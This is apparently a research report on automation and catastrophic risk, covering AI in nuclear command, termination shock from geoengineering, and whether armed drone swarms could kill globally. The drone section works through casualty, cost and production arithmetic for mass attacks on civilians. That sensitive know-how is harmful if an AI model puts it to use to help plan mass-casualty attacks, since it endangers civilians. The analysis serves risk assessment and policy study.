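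Russia's published policy allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, probably in part because its land-based missiles and submarines were untouched. Early-warning radars may be more dangerous targets, since a state that loses them could fear that a first strike is coming. Ukrainian drones damaged one at Armavir in southern Russia in May 2024, and Russia again did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Kimball also counts an Indian attack during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan as a strike on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in that conflict.

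Three attacks without a nuclear response are only mildly reassuring. If each attack had a 5 percent chance of provoking one, there would still have been an 86 percent chance that none did.

Drones let Ukraine hit an airfield as far away as Siberia. Because it had few other ways to do this, the right comparison is with no attack at all, not with an attack by a more careful human crew. Cheap drones give more states, and perhaps non-state groups, a way to damage nuclear forces during an otherwise conventional war. Using drones to kill large numbers of civilians is a separate danger.

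Submarines are the most secure means of retaliation because an enemy cannot easily find them, but Maas and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper naval drones could track them. Drones can also stay in sensitive waters for a long time. Even if a government sent them only to watch, its rival might conclude that they were scouting for a first strike.

An attacker would have to find all of a country's submarines at once, because even one could retaliate heavily. A single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, most with several warheads. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one escapes. Few leaders would accept those odds. Britain is more vulnerable because it has no other nuclear forces and may have only one armed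 submarine at sea, in which case the enemy's chance of success would be 90 percent.

The calculation assumes that finding one submarine does not make it easier to find the next. A breakthrough in sensors could reveal them all at once, which would be far more destabilising than a gradual improvement. The sea makes such a breakthrough difficult. Radio barely penetrates salt water, so a drone deep below the surface cannot easily report what it has found, and a nuclear-powered submarine can outrun most small drones. Leaders might still overestimate what the other side's drones can do and act on that belief.

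### The case that automation lowers the risk

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. AI might reduce false alarms, give leaders more time and make retaliation more certain, so that nobody feels forced to fire first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds better planning and maintenance to the possible benefits, and argues that AI could even strengthen human oversight.

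The clearest benefit of automating early warning would be fewer false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false partly because it showed so few missiles. Software that compared the satellite data with radar and weather reports might have rejected the warning immediately. But the incident is also evidence against automation, because a person caught the machine's mistake. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack that could teach a system to distinguish one from a false alarm.

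People can also come to trust a warning system more as it improves. In the earlier fault-tree example, a serious false alarm came once in ten years and one in a hundred led to a launch, a risk of 0.1 percent per year. Suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but leaders trust the system so much more that they would act on one false alarm in ten. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.1, which is still 0.1 percent per year.

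Real attacks are so rare that most of the improved system's alarms would still be false, though more trust in it would seem reasonable to leaders. If the yearly chance of a real attack is 0.1 percent and the system never misses one, there are ten false alarms for every real one. The argument therefore centres on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Fewer false alarms make the world safer only if leaders remain nearly as sceptical of each alarm as before.

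Faster analysis could also give leaders several more minutes to decide, but whether they could use that time depends on the military's procedures. A command that receives its assessment sooner can let the president wait, or it can plan to launch sooner. According to an article in War on the Rocks, hasty integration could lead to errors that spread unnoticed and processing too fast for people to supervise, even with humans in the loop.

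The best argument for Perimeter is that it made retaliation more secure. A Soviet leader who trusted the system could ignore a doubtful warning, because the country could strike back even if the warning was true. This may have made Soviet leaders more patient. But the system could do little to deter the United States, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system. Schwartz and Horowitz prefer stronger retaliatory forces that remain under human control, which would be about as reassuring without the danger of a malfunction or a hacked launch system. That seems the better option for any country that can afford it, though a poorer nuclear state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may disagree.

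Automation that checks a warning or detects a failing part probably reduces risk, if people can question its results. The case is weaker for systems that recommend a strike, and weakest for those that carry one out. There is little public evidence on how well any of them work, because militaries keep their warning data secret.

### Pledges to keep humans in charge

By late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea.

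The statements differ in scope. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Trump administration's promise of May 2026 is broader, since it keeps a human in the loop for informing the president's decisions as well as carrying them out. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It has also opposed including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that the law does not define it.

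These are all declarations of policy, which a government can change. Perry World House noted in November 2026 that governments had not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's list, the major nuclear powers have no active talks on how to apply or enforce the principle.

In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that the resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea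 voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Most of these states accept the resolution's central idea but didn't support it, possibly because it covers the whole command system and asks for published details, which goes well beyond a promise of human control over the final decision.

Wider talks on military AI have made little more progress. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed a set of 20 principles, and Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that neither the United States nor China signed. At talks in Geneva in 2026, many participants stressed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but Russia firmly opposed binding measures, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

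A government could build a system like Perimeter today and still claim to keep the basic pledge, because Perimeter had people in the loop. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* goes further, proposing that leaders should, at a minimum, know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The last condition would be the hardest to meet, since it may require changing plans for rapid launch as well as software. Kimball recommends moving away from such plans and holding technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation.

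A ban on automated launch would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state is very unlikely to let a rival examine the code in its command system. Schwartz and Horowitz think that checking compliance might be impossible. They still favour a legally binding ban, written into each country's domestic law, because breaking a formal commitment would have worse consequences for a government than dropping a line from a policy paper.

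## How stratospheric geoengineering could fail, and what machines have to do with it

Stratospheric geoengineering, which nobody has tried on a large scale, would put particles in the same layer of the atmosphere where soot would collect after a nuclear war. The main fear is termination shock, in which stopping the injections would bring decades of postponed warming in about ten years.

### How the particles would cool the planet

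In the best-studied design, high-flying jets release sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter a small share of sunlight back into space. Volcanoes have the same effect. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. In climate models, each million tonnes injected per year cools the planet by roughly 0.1°C, so masking 2°C of warming would take about one Pinatubo every year.

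Stratospheric geoengineering would be cheap. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026), an economic study, cites estimates of a few billion dollars a year at first and 10 to 20 billion at full scale. Cutting emissions would cost around a trillion dollars a year. But geoengineering would leave the greenhouse gases in the air, where they would keep acidifying the oceans. The Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* describes the method as a mask that does nothing about the causes of warming. It might have to continue for 100 years or more while carbon dioxide levels peaked and fell, according to Sky News' *Reflecting sunlight into space could 'buy time' against global warming* (2025).

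### How fast the warming would return

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) wrote that the particles would leave the stratosphere over "about five or ten years". Current estimates are much shorter. Hartzmark and Shue give one to two years, as does *What Is Termination Shock?*, a 2026 explainer from SRM360, an information service on reflecting sunlight.

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) uses measurements taken after large volcanic eruptions, which show the quantity of particles shrinking by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) each year. At that rate, about 92 percent of the particles remain after a month, half after eight months, 5 percent after three years and less than 1 percent after five. Baum's lower figure is about right for the time until nearly all the particles have gone, but it is several times too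 long as an average lifetime. Using it as an average understates the danger, because people would have less time to restart geoengineering than it implies.

Temperatures would rise gradually after the particles were lost because the oceans warm slowly. Parker and Irvine cite simulations in which a sudden change in heating produces about a quarter of its eventual warming within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. If a programme masking 2°C of warming stopped suddenly, temperatures would therefore rise by about 1°C in roughly the first ten years, on top of any new warming. For comparison, the world now warms by about 0.2°C per decade.

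Modelled rates of warming after a programme stops vary widely, mainly because the modelled programmes differ so much. *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption*, from Reflective, an organisation that plans geoengineering research, considers a small programme that reaches 0.5°C of cooling after ten years and then stops. About 0.2°C of warming would return within two years. At the other extreme, *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations with warming of about 2°C per decade, ten times the current rate. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) repeats a 2007 estimate by Matthews and Caldeira of up to 20 times the current rate. Under the rule that half the masked warming returns within a decade, a rise of 2°C over a full decade would require a programme that had masked about 4°C, though warming in the first few years would be faster than the average.

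The planet would end up about as warm as it would have been without geoengineering, so the extra harm comes mostly from the speed of the warming. SRM360 cites a study in which species would have to migrate almost three times faster than under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate. Land would also warm faster than the sea, which would disturb regional rainfall.

Parker and Irvine identify three conditions that must all hold for a stop to cause a termination shock: the programme must be masking a lot of warming, it must end suddenly, and it must stay off for many months. If people will accept at most 0.2°C of warming per decade, a programme masking about 0.4°C could still be switched off overnight. A larger one could end safely if its operators took about 50 years to remove each degree of cooling. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues simulated temporary gaps as well as a permanent stop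 in *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (2024). According to SRM360, a one-year gap in a large programme lost about 20 percent of the cooling, which soon recovered.

### The double catastrophe argument

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra argued that another catastrophe could keep the injections off for long enough to matter, even though everyone would badly want to restart them. Their argument has six steps.

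1. Countries keep emitting greenhouse gases while geoengineering holds the temperature down, so the masked warming grows.
2. If the injections stop, that warming returns rapidly.
3. As long as anyone is able to continue the injections, fear of the warming will keep them going.
4. A pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster could leave nobody able to continue.
5. The warming would then strike survivors who were already struggling to feed themselves.
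6. The two disasters together could permanently end advanced civilisation, or even kill everyone.

Physics supports the claim that warming would return rapidly after a sudden stop, but high emissions are an assumption. Baum and colleagues mention economists who expect lower emissions, because fear of such a stop might push governments to cut them. If governments did so, less warming would return.

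The size of disaster needed to stop the injections depends on who runs the programme. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have stopped a programme run by a broad international coalition, since the United States and other countries kept their industry. A programme run by one country could fail much more easily, but its neighbours could take over the injections. Researchers disagree about whether one country would start a programme alone. Hartzmark and Shue think a country facing deadly heat might, while the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

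The argument about food is fairly convincing. If a pandemic ended trade between regions, fertiliser and fuel would run out and farmers would go back to manual labour, which people have managed for most of history. But the climate would also be changing noticeably every few years. A few days of heat while crops are flowering can ruin a harvest, and nobody would be left to forecast which crops would suit next year's weather. Even farmers who guessed correctly might not have the seeds. Survivors could store food from good years, but farming would get harder as the temperature rose.

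The argument that this would lead to extinction is much weaker. Baum and colleagues call their own account a crude sketch and conclude only that they cannot rule extinction out, which is not evidence for it. Warming would be uneven, and some cold regions would probably become easier to farm. As with nuclear winter, extinction would require every refuge to fail. Survivors in a world that had never tried geoengineering would also face a hot climate, though they would have had longer to adapt to it. Geoengineering would mainly make the first disaster deadlier, not more likely, though Baum and colleagues concede that it might leave society stronger beforehand and so better able to endure that disaster.

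In a nuclear war, soot would make the world much colder just as the injections stopped. The soot and the sulphur particles would then both clear, and survivors of the famine would face the end of nuclear winter and the return of the warming that the injections had masked at the same time. Tang and Kemp call this a global frost followed by a global furnace, and found no study that had modelled the two together. The soot might also help, because it could stay up for several years and postpone the warming, giving survivors more time to get aircraft flying again.

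### The chance of an interruption over 200 years

No one knows how often a disaster would stop the injections. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5 percent chance per year that a programme ends for any reason. The table uses the same formula as for nuclear war, 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, to show the chance of at least one interruption.

| Length of programme | 0.1% per year | 0.5% per year | 1% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
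| 50 years | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 years | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 years | 18% | 63% | 87% |

A 200-year programme with a yearly interruption risk of 0.1 to 1 percent thus has an 18 to 87 percent chance of being interrupted. That yearly range is plausible but poorly supported. Tang and Kemp cite estimates that an extreme solar storm has a 0.46 to 20.3 percent chance of occurring in about a decade, or roughly 0.05 to 2.2 percent per year. Nuclear war has a yearly probability of the same order, but many possible nuclear wars would not stop a programme with bases on several continents.

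To cause termination shock, an interruption would also have to come while the programme was masking a lot of warming. A programme that builds up and winds down slowly masks little in its first and last decades. If only the middle 120 years carried a risk of termination shock, the range would fall to between 11 and 70 percent.

Estimates of the damage differ even more than estimates of the probability. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, if carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million and the programme is masking about 1.5°C of warming, termination permanently cuts productivity by 12.5 percent, on top of renewed climate damage. That would be a severe economic loss, but nowhere near the end of civilisation. Their figure depends only on how much warming the programme was masking, so it leaves out the effects of whatever disaster stopped the programme, and Baum and colleagues' argument depends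 on those effects.

### Whether backup aircraft could prevent it

Parker and Irvine think people have greatly overestimated the risk of termination shock. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so an attacker would find it hard to destroy enough of them. Even if an attack succeeded, the temperature would hardly change for months, and any capable country with spare aircraft could use that time to resume the injections. No government could end the programme alone either, because it would have to prevent all the others from continuing.

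They also tested whether a poorer world could afford to continue geoengineering. If the world's 20 largest economies shared a cost of 50 billion dollars a year, global output would have to fall by more than 90 percent before the bill exceeded 1 percent of their combined income. Even after losing 70 percent of its economy, China or the United States could pay the whole bill alone with less than 1 percent of its income. For comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21 percent.

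However, affordability is a poor test of whether a country could continue geoengineering after the worst disasters. After a nuclear war, a government might have the money on paper but no working refinery, runway or supply of sulphur. Backup aircraft help only if they survive whatever destroyed the main fleet. Parker and Irvine accept that backup equipment would not help if a global catastrophe destroyed every capable country's ability to continue.

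An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this concession matters. Suppose the yearly chance of a stoppage is 1 percent: 0.9 percent from ordinary causes, such as a terrorist attack or a regional war, and 0.1 percent from a global catastrophe. Backup aircraft fail to restore the injections in one of every hundred ordinary stoppages, but in nine of every ten global catastrophes. The yearly chance of a long interruption is then 0.009 percent plus 0.09 percent, or about 0.1 percent. Over 200 years, the backup aircraft cut the risk of a long interruption from 87 to 18 percent. But about nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from global catastrophes, when termination shock would do the most harm.

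Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would prepare properly or react sensibly. By one estimate, another 3 billion vaccine doses during the COVID-19 pandemic would have brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. Parker and Irvine themselves mention New Orleans and Fukushima, where people failed to prepare for known dangers. But vaccines may not be a fair comparison, because no single country could have vaccinated the world, while a few dozen aircraft would be enough for one country to slow the warming for everyone.

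Parker and Irvine add that societies already depend on farming and health care, which would also fail in a global calamity. That is true, and it makes dependence on geoengineering less unusual, but losing geoengineering would still add to the survivors' losses.

### Four kinds of contribution to catastrophic risk

Tang and Kemp's scheme has four categories, and termination shock belongs mainly to the last.

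| Kind of contribution | Examples for geoengineering | Tang and Kemp's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Severe ozone loss from badly chosen particles, or an unforeseen tipping point | No known effect seems large enough, but surprises are possible |
| Interaction with other hazards | A solar storm that grounds the aircraft, or a nuclear winter followed by rapid warming | Geoengineering is unlikely to start another disaster, except perhaps a war, but could make one much worse |
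| Systemic risk | Changes in rainfall and disease that strain food supplies, hospitals and relations between countries | The effects look modest, but few people have studied them |
| Latent risk | Masked warming that returns when some other disaster stops the injections | The greatest concern, if the programme masks a lot of warming |

Geoengineering would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder but some unlikely ones worse. For example, a nuclear war that stopped the injections would set off a latent risk of geoengineering. Ten years of stable temperatures would be good evidence that the particles do little direct harm, but almost no evidence of what would happen after a collapse.

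The amount of cooling matters in every row of the table. Tang and Kemp think a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk. But they doubt the world would stick to one, because governments are most likely to turn to geoengineering when warming is already severe and cooperation is poor.

### Uncrewed aircraft and automated control

A geoengineering programme would need constant adjustment. After a large volcanic eruption, for example, its operators would have to reduce the injections within weeks, and perhaps increase them in the other hemisphere to keep the two balanced. Tang and Kemp expect these demands to make the programme depend on software. They cite proposals to manage it with deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which an AI system improves by trial and error. Such a system might make decisions that nobody can explain, or draw wrong conclusions from incomplete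 data.

The published analysis covers little else. Tang and Kemp also discuss cyberattacks and the effect of solar storms on automated aircraft, and Parker and Irvine give cyberattacks one sentence. The remaining arguments for and against automation are inferred from how machines fail elsewhere.

Uncrewed aircraft are attractive mainly because they could keep flying when pilots could not. In a severe pandemic, airfields and fuel depots might be intact while most of the staff were sick, dead or afraid to come to work. But uncrewed aircraft still need mechanics to maintain them and people to produce their fuel and sulphur. A mostly automated base with a year's supplies might keep operating for about a year, which could be long enough for a society to recover from the worst of the pandemic. To continue for decades without people, machines would also have to run the mines, refineries and factories,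 and no such system exists.

Automation would therefore help most in disasters that hurt people but spare equipment, and could do harm in the opposite kind. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could cause electrical failures lasting months or years, longer than the programme could safely stay off. Tang and Kemp point out that radiation limits would ground human crews, a problem uncrewed aircraft do not have. But the same storm would damage the electronics those aircraft need to fly. After a nuclear war, uncrewed aircraft would help little if the runways had also been destroyed.

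Shared software is a less obvious danger. Suppose ten bases each use different control software, and each has a 5 percent chance in a given year of a fault that grounds its aircraft. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten stop in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same software and the fault affects every copy, the chance is 5 percent. Having many airfields, which is central to Parker and Irvine's case, protects against bombs and earthquakes but not against a faulty update to software they all share.

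Termination shock sets in slowly, so engineers would have months to repair a fault that grounded the fleet. The failure would be obvious, and a functioning society would probably fix it in time. An error in a system that kept flying but injected somewhat too much aerosol, or put too much into one hemisphere, might take longer to notice because natural variation in the weather would hide the effect at first. It could shift rainfall for years before anyone traced the cause.

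Parker and Irvine concede that a cyberattack might conceivably disable a whole geoengineering system at once, which a physical attack could hardly do. Tang and Kemp cite the criminals who shut down an American fuel pipeline in 2021 and collected a ransom of about 5 million dollars, and a disgruntled former employee's attack in Maroochy, Australia, in 2000. A geoengineering programme would be an obvious target for such attacks, since it would employ many people and anger many others. To succeed, though, an attacker would have to keep the aircraft grounded for many months while governments tried to replace the software or fly the aircraft by hand.

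That last option could disappear if automation worked well for a long time. After 50 years without pilots, few people might know how to fly the missions or calculate the injections, and the aircraft might not even have cockpits. The safest arrangement is probably a mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, with separate software at different bases and regular practice at running the programme by hand. This would cost more, and Tang and Kemp warn that pressure to save money usually weakens backup systems.

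If uncrewed aircraft kept the injections going through a pandemic, they would make a catastrophe less severe. Nobody has estimated whether that benefit would outweigh the shared faults.

### Research, companies and bans in 2026

The machines for stratospheric geoengineering are still at the planning stage. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* includes a feasibility study for a new aircraft and the development of equipment to handle sulphur dioxide. It sets out three phases of research before any monitored cooling: two to three years of basic work, four to eight years with small outdoor experiments, and four to eleven years to learn how the particles spread around the world. Done in sequence, these phases would take 10 to 22 years and cost about 0.4 to 1.4 billion dollars, but a government in a hurry could skip some of them.

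Interest is growing all the same. In *'It's extremely controversial'*, the climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026) that geoengineering had been "pretty taboo for a long time". Britain now funds research on it through two public agencies. In *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*, Zarakas, Chay and colleagues (2026) describe a marked rise in activity and growing private investment, much of it in stratospheric particles. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from the technology, and that regulation is falling behind. Such rivalry could produce several independent fleets, which would provide backup but make coordination harder.

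Opponents have mostly tried to stop the technology before it exists. Hartzmark and Shue list three examples. In 2023, an advisory committee of the United Nations Human Rights Council recommended prohibiting development of the technology and restricting outdoor experiments. Mexico announced measures to prohibit experiments the same year. In 2025, the German Environment Agency recommended an international agreement not to use the technology. The committee and the agency can only advise, and Mexico's measures would not bind other countries.

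## Whether armed drones alone could kill on a global scale

Armed drones are the only kind of robot that might cause a global catastrophe without another hazard causing most of the deaths. They would do their harm while operating, unlike geoengineering aircraft, which would do most of their harm if they stopped. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, attributes 80 percent of casualties in the Ukraine war to drone strikes.

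For drones alone to kill 10 percent of humanity, about 830 million people, five things would have to be true.

1. Drones are cheap enough for somebody to afford at least one for every victim.
2. Factories can make that many, and the drones can attack without pilots.
3. They can reach people almost everywhere.
4. Enough of them get past defences.
5. Somebody orders them to attack civilians around the world, or they do so by mistake.

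Reaching enough people to cause a global catastrophe is much easier than reaching everyone, as extinction would require. An attacker who wanted to kill a tenth of humanity could concentrate on big cities, whereas one who wanted to cause extinction would also have to find people in remote places, such as herders in Mongolia.

### Turchin's cost model

Turchin gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*. He starts with a deliberately oversimplified calculation that assumes 10 billion people, drones that each kill exactly one person, and no defences. Small drones with cameras sold for about 30 dollars in 2018, so 10 billion of them would cost 300 billion dollars. Turchin thought this too much even for a superpower and set the limit at 100 billion dollars, roughly the cost of a fleet of new missile submarines. That allows 10 dollars per drone.

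Turchin expected mass production to lower the price further. The paper uses a standard rule for manufacturing costs, under which making 1,000 times as many units cuts the cost of each to a seventh. A drone that costs a little under $10 in bulk would then cost about $1.30, and 10 billion of them would cost $13 billion.

The model leaves out transport, range and failure. A billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, about as much as one very large cargo ship can carry, or about 1,300 loads for an aircraft that lifts 75 tonnes. Ten billion would weigh a million tonnes. Somebody would have to unload the drones close to their victims, because a small battery-powered drone flies for about 10 minutes and covers 1 or 2 kilometres.

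A drone with a range of 2 kilometres can reach an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. Covering the world's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land would take at least 12 million release points. Excluding ice and desert would still leave millions. Turchin accepts that the drones would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with larger drones carrying them, and that people on very remote islands might survive anyway.

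Failures raise the cost in a simple way. If an attacker wants to cause *D* deaths, each drone costs *c*, and a share *s* of the drones kill somebody, the bill for the drones is

*cD / s*.

Turchin's first calculation sets *s* at 1. According to Choussat, 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets, so the table sets *s* at 0.25. The table also compares the price Turchin hoped for with 500 dollars, about what a small battlefield drone costs now.

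| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost at 10 dollars each | Cost at 500 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 million | $40 million | $2 billion |
| 830 million | 3.3 billion | $33 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 8.3 billion | 33 billion | $330 billion | $17 trillion |

The world's armed forces spent about 2.7 trillion dollars in 2024. The cost estimates for a drone attack are still too low, because they leave out carriers and crews and assume that every drone that arrives kills a different person. The cost per death would also rise as an attack went on, because the first victims would be in crowded places with no warning, while later ones would be behind closed doors or far from any city.

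Turchin derives four conditions for drone swarms to become a global catastrophic risk from the usual objections. Artificial general intelligence must arrive late relative to narrower AI and manufacturing, since otherwise it would become the main danger first. Drones must cost less than a dollar each, and defences must lag behind them. Militaries must also want swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

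### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

Turchin was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. In the film, militaries build tiny autonomous drones, terrorists get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped make the film, said it was meant to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". A few people might be enough to use a million autonomous drones, whereas an army of a million riflemen needs a million people willing to shoot.

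Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dismissed the film as science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he attacked: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre didn't deny that the technology existed, and he thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. But he argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

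Russell and three colleagues wrote a reply, which *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. They pointed out that manufacturers were already mass-producing small attack drones and that the US Air Force had released 103 tiny unarmed drones from three fighter jets in 2016. They expected autonomous drones to become cheaper than assault rifles, and noted that the Islamic State had a budget of about 2 billion dollars in 2015. On defences, they cited the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941, when British countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective after nine months and 40,000 bomber flights.

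That example shows that defenders can take a long time to catch up. But German bombing killed roughly 43,000 British civilians in that period, about one per flight, even though almost nothing stopped the bombers. Drones that pick out individuals would presumably waste less effort, but the example suggests that killing people in large numbers is harder than flying weapons over them.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that non-state groups would carry out larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually real coordination between drones, but thought these groups were unlikely to reach the scale of mass destruction. In an extract that CNAS published, Scharre adds that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will respond. This seems right, since both sides expected the drones to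 work and argued mostly about whether governments would build them to kill civilians and whether governments could keep control of them.

Eight years later, governments mass-produce small lethal drones, as the film-makers expected, but for use against soldiers and vehicles. No terrorist group has launched anything like the attacks in the film.

### Production and prices in 2026

Maas and colleagues based their doubts about autonomous weapons partly on limited supply. They cited a 2019 forecast that militaries worldwide would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They also noted that people bought around 5 million consumer drones in 2020.

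The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Ukraine alone now makes 10 million drones a year and wants to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most are small FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimates 8 to 9 million of these for 2026. Deliveries to the defence ministry rose almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025 (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). Drones that can fly deep into Russia are much scarcer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts average output at 300 a day, or about 110,000 a year.

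Limited supply is no longer a good reason to think that drones could not kill a million people, the threshold Maas and colleagues use, but it is still a good reason to doubt that they could kill 830 million. At 10 million a year, making the 3.3 billion drones in the table would take about 330 years. If output doubled every year, it would take less than nine years, but few industries grow that fast for long. However, the electronics industry makes more than a billion smartphones a year, with many of the same parts, so a determined superpower could probably build billions of small drones within a decade or two, though it would be hard to hide.

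Drone prices have not moved towards Turchin's figures. Choussat puts an ordinary attack drone at about 500 dollars, and a module that lets it follow a target after losing contact with its pilot at about 500 more. By Turchin's own manufacturing rule, cutting the price from 500 dollars to 10 would take a millionfold increase in output, to 10 trillion drones a year. A 10-dollar weapon would therefore have to be much simpler than the drones used in Ukraine. This isn't impossible, since battlefield drones are bigger than those in Turchin's model, but nobody has shown that such a cheap machine could navigate to people without a pilot.

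Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, one of the film-makers who answered Scharre, that a drone swarm attack with 100,000 casualties would cost 40 million dollars. This assumes that each drone costs 100 dollars, half of them succeed and delivery doubles the total. A single North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated 18 to 53 million dollars. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but might attract states that cannot obtain nuclear material.

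### Whether self-copying machines would remove the limit

A machine that built copies of itself would make factory output almost irrelevant. Starting from one machine, 33 doublings would produce 8.6 billion, more than one for every person alive. At one doubling a month, that would take less than three years.

*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) defines a self-replicator, following the nanotechnology researchers Phoenix and Drexler, as an engineered system that can duplicate itself exactly in an environment with limited resources. The paper discusses "grey goo", a scenario in which microscopic replicators feed on living things and destroy the biosphere. In 2000 Robert Freitas estimated that carbon-rich replicators could convert about a quarter of the Earth's biomass in as little as a few weeks. But he also calculated that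 they would give off enough heat for defenders to detect them and respond.

Nobody has built a drone that can copy itself, at any size. The main obstacle is that it would have to make all its own parts, including motors, batteries and computer chips. Chips come from plants that cost billions of dollars and depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, so the drone would need to do the work of much of the world's industry. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but a person still has to buy the electronics and assemble the printer. Living things copy themselves, which proves that physics allows it, but they rely on chemistry that engineers cannot yet design from scratch.

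There is also little reason to want such a machine. Phoenix and Drexler argued that fully autonomous replicators would probably be an inefficient way to manufacture things, and that equipment controlled by a central computer would be safer and cheaper. An army would also worry that a weapon that multiplies without supervision could attack its owner and would be very hard to recall. A state that wants more drones can build another factory. Factories run by robots are more realistic, but Scharre told CFR, an American foreign policy institute, in an interview that robots were not likely to build and launch other robots on their own any time soon.

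If somebody built self-copying weapons, ordinary defences would be much less effective. After 99 percent of the weapons were destroyed, the rest could restore the original number in fewer than seven doublings. Each doubling would take materials and energy, though, and the last would take as much as all the earlier ones combined. Self-copying would remove the manufacturing limit, but the machines would still need a way to cross oceans and get through walls.

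### Autonomy, defences and casualties

The supply of pilots limits a drone war almost as much as factory output does. If 100,000 pilots each flew ten drones a day, they would need about nine years to use 3.3 billion drones. Any pilot could also refuse to take part.

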